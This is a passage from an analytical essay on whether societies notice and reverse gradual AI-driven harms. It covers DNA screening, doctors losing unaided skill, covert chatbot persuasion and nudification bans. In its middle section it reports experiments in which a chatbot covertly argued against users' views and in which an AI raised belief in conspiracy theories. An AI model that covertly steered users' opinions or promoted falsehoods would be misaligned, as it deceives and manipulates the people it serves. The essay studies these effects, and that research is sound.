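Software flaws may also be the wrong target. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems more often than software flaws. Kutscher's figures partly support this. In 32% of the 2025 intrusions where investigators knew how attackers got in, the attackers had exploited a flaw, so perfect patching would not have blocked the methods used in the other two-thirds or so. But exploiting flaws was the most common single method, and agents could presumably detect many bad configurations too.

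### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check why a customer wants a sequence as well as the sequence itself. Only the companies have to adopt this screening, so, like a browser update, it protects people who do nothing themselves.

Even so, adoption of screening is incomplete, largely because US law has left it to the companies. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but screening was still voluntary in January 2026, as Amodei noted.

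Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who promise to screen orders, account for about 80% of the market by a commonly quoted estimate. If their checks caught 95% of the dangerous orders they received, and customers chose providers at random in proportion to sales, their screening would stop 76% of all dangerous orders. But a customer who deliberately chose a provider that doesn't screen would face no check. The MIT test with the 1918 influenza sequence also suggests that a promise to screen doesn't guarantee an effective check.

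Early warning has helped improve the software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that this software no longer recognised them. They told DNA providers and software makers privately before publishing the finding in *Science* in October 2025. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The warning could not make companies start screening if they weren't already doing so.

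### Why some defences spread faster

Defenders act fastest when they can both make a repair and deliver it themselves. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says this was faster than in open-source software mainly because companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

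Email filters have the same advantage. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025 as automatic controls improved. Attackers moved to the telephone, and voice phishing rose to 11%. No equivalent filter stops a persuasive caller from reaching a company's help desk, so each company has to train its own staff.

Defences spread slowly when one group finds the problem, another writes the fix and a third has to interrupt a service to install it. DNA screening is technically simpler, but a company that skips it saves money while others bear the risk. Wider screening therefore probably depends on governments requiring it.

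For open-source software, repair capacity now limits defenders more than access to AI does. At the patching rate between May and November, another month of head start would have produced about 97 more patches, while doubling the maintainers' capacity over the same five months would have produced about 532 more.

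## Whether gradual changes are noticed and reversed

People usually notice a cyberattack eventually, because money disappears or a hospital's computers stop working, but they might never notice the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Such a change can become entrenched only if people miss it while it is still easy to undo, or notice it and fail to undo it. Much of the evidence on whether people notice and reverse gradual changes comes from outside AI, but there are now a few direct studies of AI.

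### How soon the unusual becomes normal

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly people get used to slow changes in temperature, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after about five years of them. Their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially the most recent of those years.

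People stopped commenting on extreme temperatures long before the temperatures stopped affecting them, so they hadn't simply adapted. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and extreme temperatures still made it more negative after five to ten years.

A moving baseline of this kind puts a ceiling on how large a steady change can ever seem. If something changes by g a year, and the memories people compare it with are on average L years old, then

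perceived change = g × L

however long the change has been going on. Suppose again that the share of public decisions made by people falls by 30 percentage points, and take L as four years. If the fall takes ten years, it never seems larger than 12 points. If it takes 40 years, it never seems larger than 3. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation on climate projections with high emissions and found that, even as the country warmed enormously, about a quarter of years this century would seem cooler than expected.

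The study measured what people chose to post about, which isn't quite the same as what they noticed. Someone can know that the climate is warming and still not tweet about a mild March. The results also cover only ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

### Turning a trend into a yes-or-no question

Princeton, New Jersey, has had few dramatic climate disasters, but its residents used to skate on Lake Carnegie and now mostly can't. A student's research into the lake's history led to the experiments in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, in which people saw either the winter temperatures of a fictional town or a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong in both records. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed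 more.

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports that, among 799 people, those who saw a lake record perceived a greater impact from climate change than those who saw temperatures. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the lake group above roughly 66% of the temperature group. The effect also appeared with real data.

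In a follow-up with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and agreed more about when it had happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual. The method therefore makes a real change easier to see partly by misleading people about its timing. The experiments didn't test whether people who saw the lake record then did anything about the change.

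These findings probably apply only partly to AI. Weather stations have kept consistent records for over a century, but hardly anyone has recorded how often officials overrule a computer's suggestion. People also choose to use AI and often like it, so its gradual effects may cause less of the discomfort that persisted in the Twitter data. However, AI gets far more news coverage than a mild winter, and a mass dismissal is sudden and easy to notice. The moving baseline is most likely to apply to gradual changes inside an organisation, such as a small yearly fall in the number of claims that a council's staff decide themselves.

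### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one of these growths. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

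Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

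Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be because their initial rates were high by chance.

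The results for examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using the tool detected growths in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had detected without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The figures also fit the explanation that Budzyń and colleagues prefer, which is that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in them worse at unaided examinations.

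*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
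| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using it. This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

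There is little other evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* gives a favourable account of a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they started using AI. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons.

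The Polish doctors did unaided examinations every week, and the Norwegian doctors went back to them after some months. So the colonoscopy studies can't show how quickly a skill returns after ten years without practice, or who would teach it once the experienced staff have retired, as in the earlier council example.

The people involved could hardly have noticed the Polish decline at the time, whatever its cause. Nothing alerts a doctor who misses a growth, and each doctor did only about 40 unaided examinations in the first period. The researchers collected the data from medical records after the second period had ended and published the result in August 2025, more than three years after the events.

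### Slow persuasion

Chatbots could also change people's opinions gradually. If a chatbot slightly favours one view in hundreds of ordinary conversations, its users may never identify a moment when it tried to persuade them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The gap was smaller on the study's attitude scale, but still about elevenfold (0.034 against 0.36 standard deviations).

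This is good evidence against the idea that slow, hidden influence is especially powerful. But the influence may have been weak because the covert group heard very little argument, not because it was hidden. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The experiment covered one policy and lasted two months, so it can't show whether small effects add up over years or fade between conversations. A one-point effect could still matter if one widely used chatbot pushed everybody in the same direction, since moving 1% of people from one side to the other changes the margin by two points.

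The result helps to explain why AI persuasion has been found in experiments but not outside them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of this outside experiments and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the difficult part is getting people's attention. Researchers pay participants to sit through the argument, but ordinary chatbot users aren't paid to listen.

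Noticing seems to protect people somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first saw a card revealing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. Disclosing that purpose made the chatbot less persuasive. The protection is probably far from complete, since the conversation that moved people by 21 points was open.

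Changes in opinion can also be reversed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could raise or lower belief in the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase. That makes a change in opinion easier to reverse than the loss of a department, provided somebody knows that people need correcting.

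AI can change society slowly, and the changes can become entrenched, without covert persuasion. The council's staff, for example, lost their role even though their views hadn't changed.

### Social media and nudification apps

Social media is the usual example of a technology that people regulated too late. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. In December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the public, Australia became the first country to make the main platforms keep out children under 16. Several other governments have since taken steps toward similar rules.

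The delay was partly due to the difficulty of finding out what social media does. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy, and once nearly everyone of that age had an account, researchers had few non-users for comparison. Some of the best evidence comes from the short period when Facebook was spreading from one American college to the next. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, and found that its arrival made students' mental health worse. Uneven diffusion made that comparison possible, but the study was published about 16 years after the period ended.

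The EU acted faster on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. A ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). It covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person made without explicit consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits both using and selling such a system, and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that sell more general AI systems need safeguards against this use, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

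Whether the ban counts as faster depends on the starting date. It took seven years from 2019, when DeepNude, the first notorious app of this kind, appeared, but only about three and a half years from the spring of 2023, when fake nudes were already on sale in criminal forums.

| | Children on social media | Nudification apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims | Many children, most of them affected slightly or not at all | An identifiable person in every image |
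| Attribution | Researchers still dispute it | The image is the evidence |
| Who loses from a rule | Some of the world's largest companies | Mostly small operators whom few people will defend |
| Dependence | Friendships, news and advertising all rely on the platforms | Almost none |

With only two cases that differ in all four respects, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Attribution seems to me the most important, because it affects the others. Victims become politically visible when they can say who harmed them, and a company can more easily resist a rule while the harm is in dispute. Jedlička similarly argues that people respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to what it objectively does. People need very little interpretation to see the harm in a fake nude of a schoolgirl.

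The EU could also amend an existing law, the AI Act, which already listed prohibited practices. Legislators added two points to that list through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, Michael McNamara, the Irish politician who steered the package through the European Parliament, led the push for the nudifier ban.

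The same package delayed rules on high-risk AI, such as systems that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU therefore acted quickly on a harm with obvious victims and postponed protection against harms that most victims could never trace. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the high-risk rules need detailed technical standards that weren't ready, and a ban doesn't. But gradual changes will usually need complicated rules like the high-risk ones.

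Passing a law is also only part of reversing a change. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU as the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). That report appeared one day after the ban began, so it doesn't test enforcement, but small operators abroad will be hard to fine. Social media companies are easy to find, but society depends on them. Australia's rule reverses the part of the change that was easiest to reverse, since it applies to the group with the least economic and political power and leaves adults, advertisers and news publishers free to carry on as before.

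The case of the council that lets AI decide rent claims is closer to social media than to nudification, because someone who wrongly loses help with rent may not know that AI was involved, and the council comes to depend on the system. Slow adoption could still help, because researchers can compare councils that use AI with those that decide claims by hand. They can no longer do this once every council has switched.

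### Detecting entrenchment early

Since adoption figures don't show which organisations could still manage without AI, the more useful measurement is what happens when the AI is off.

The Polish centres did this almost by accident. A council could do it deliberately by having staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's suggestion, then checking both sets of decisions. This would also give staff regular practice, which would slow their loss of skill. The council would have to start before it adopted the AI and keep the first year's results as a fixed baseline. If it compares each year only with the last few, it will miss a gradual decline, as people do with gradual changes in the weather.

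Small changes need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p to a rate of q at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

cases in each of the two groups or periods they compare.

| Change | Cases needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| Unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4% | 820 |
| Unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 25.4% | 3,400 |
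| Support for a policy rises from 50% to 51% | 39,000 |

One doctor would take years to reach 820 unaided examinations, but a group of hospitals that pooled their records could reach that number in months. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people can't realistically detect a one-point shift. Experiments that question the same people before and after need fewer participants, but they also need a comparison group that used an unaltered chatbot. Outside researchers can't create such a group for a commercial chatbot unless the company cooperates, so regulators might have to require companies to cooperate.

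The lake experiments suggest that it would also help to publish the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Could this council decide a week's claims without AI?" Each council would find out by trying it once a year. A map showing that 40 councils passed last year and 31 passed this year would probably get more attention than a fall in average accuracy from 91% to 89%. But a council can get steadily worse for years before it first fails, so officials would still need the underlying figures.

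They would also need to know how long it would take to go back. They could estimate this roughly by counting the people who have decided a claim unaided in the past year and how many of them will soon retire. If retraining takes two years and half the remaining experts will leave within three, the council has about a year to decide before it loses much of its ability to train anyone. This warning doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it can come while the change is still easy to reverse.
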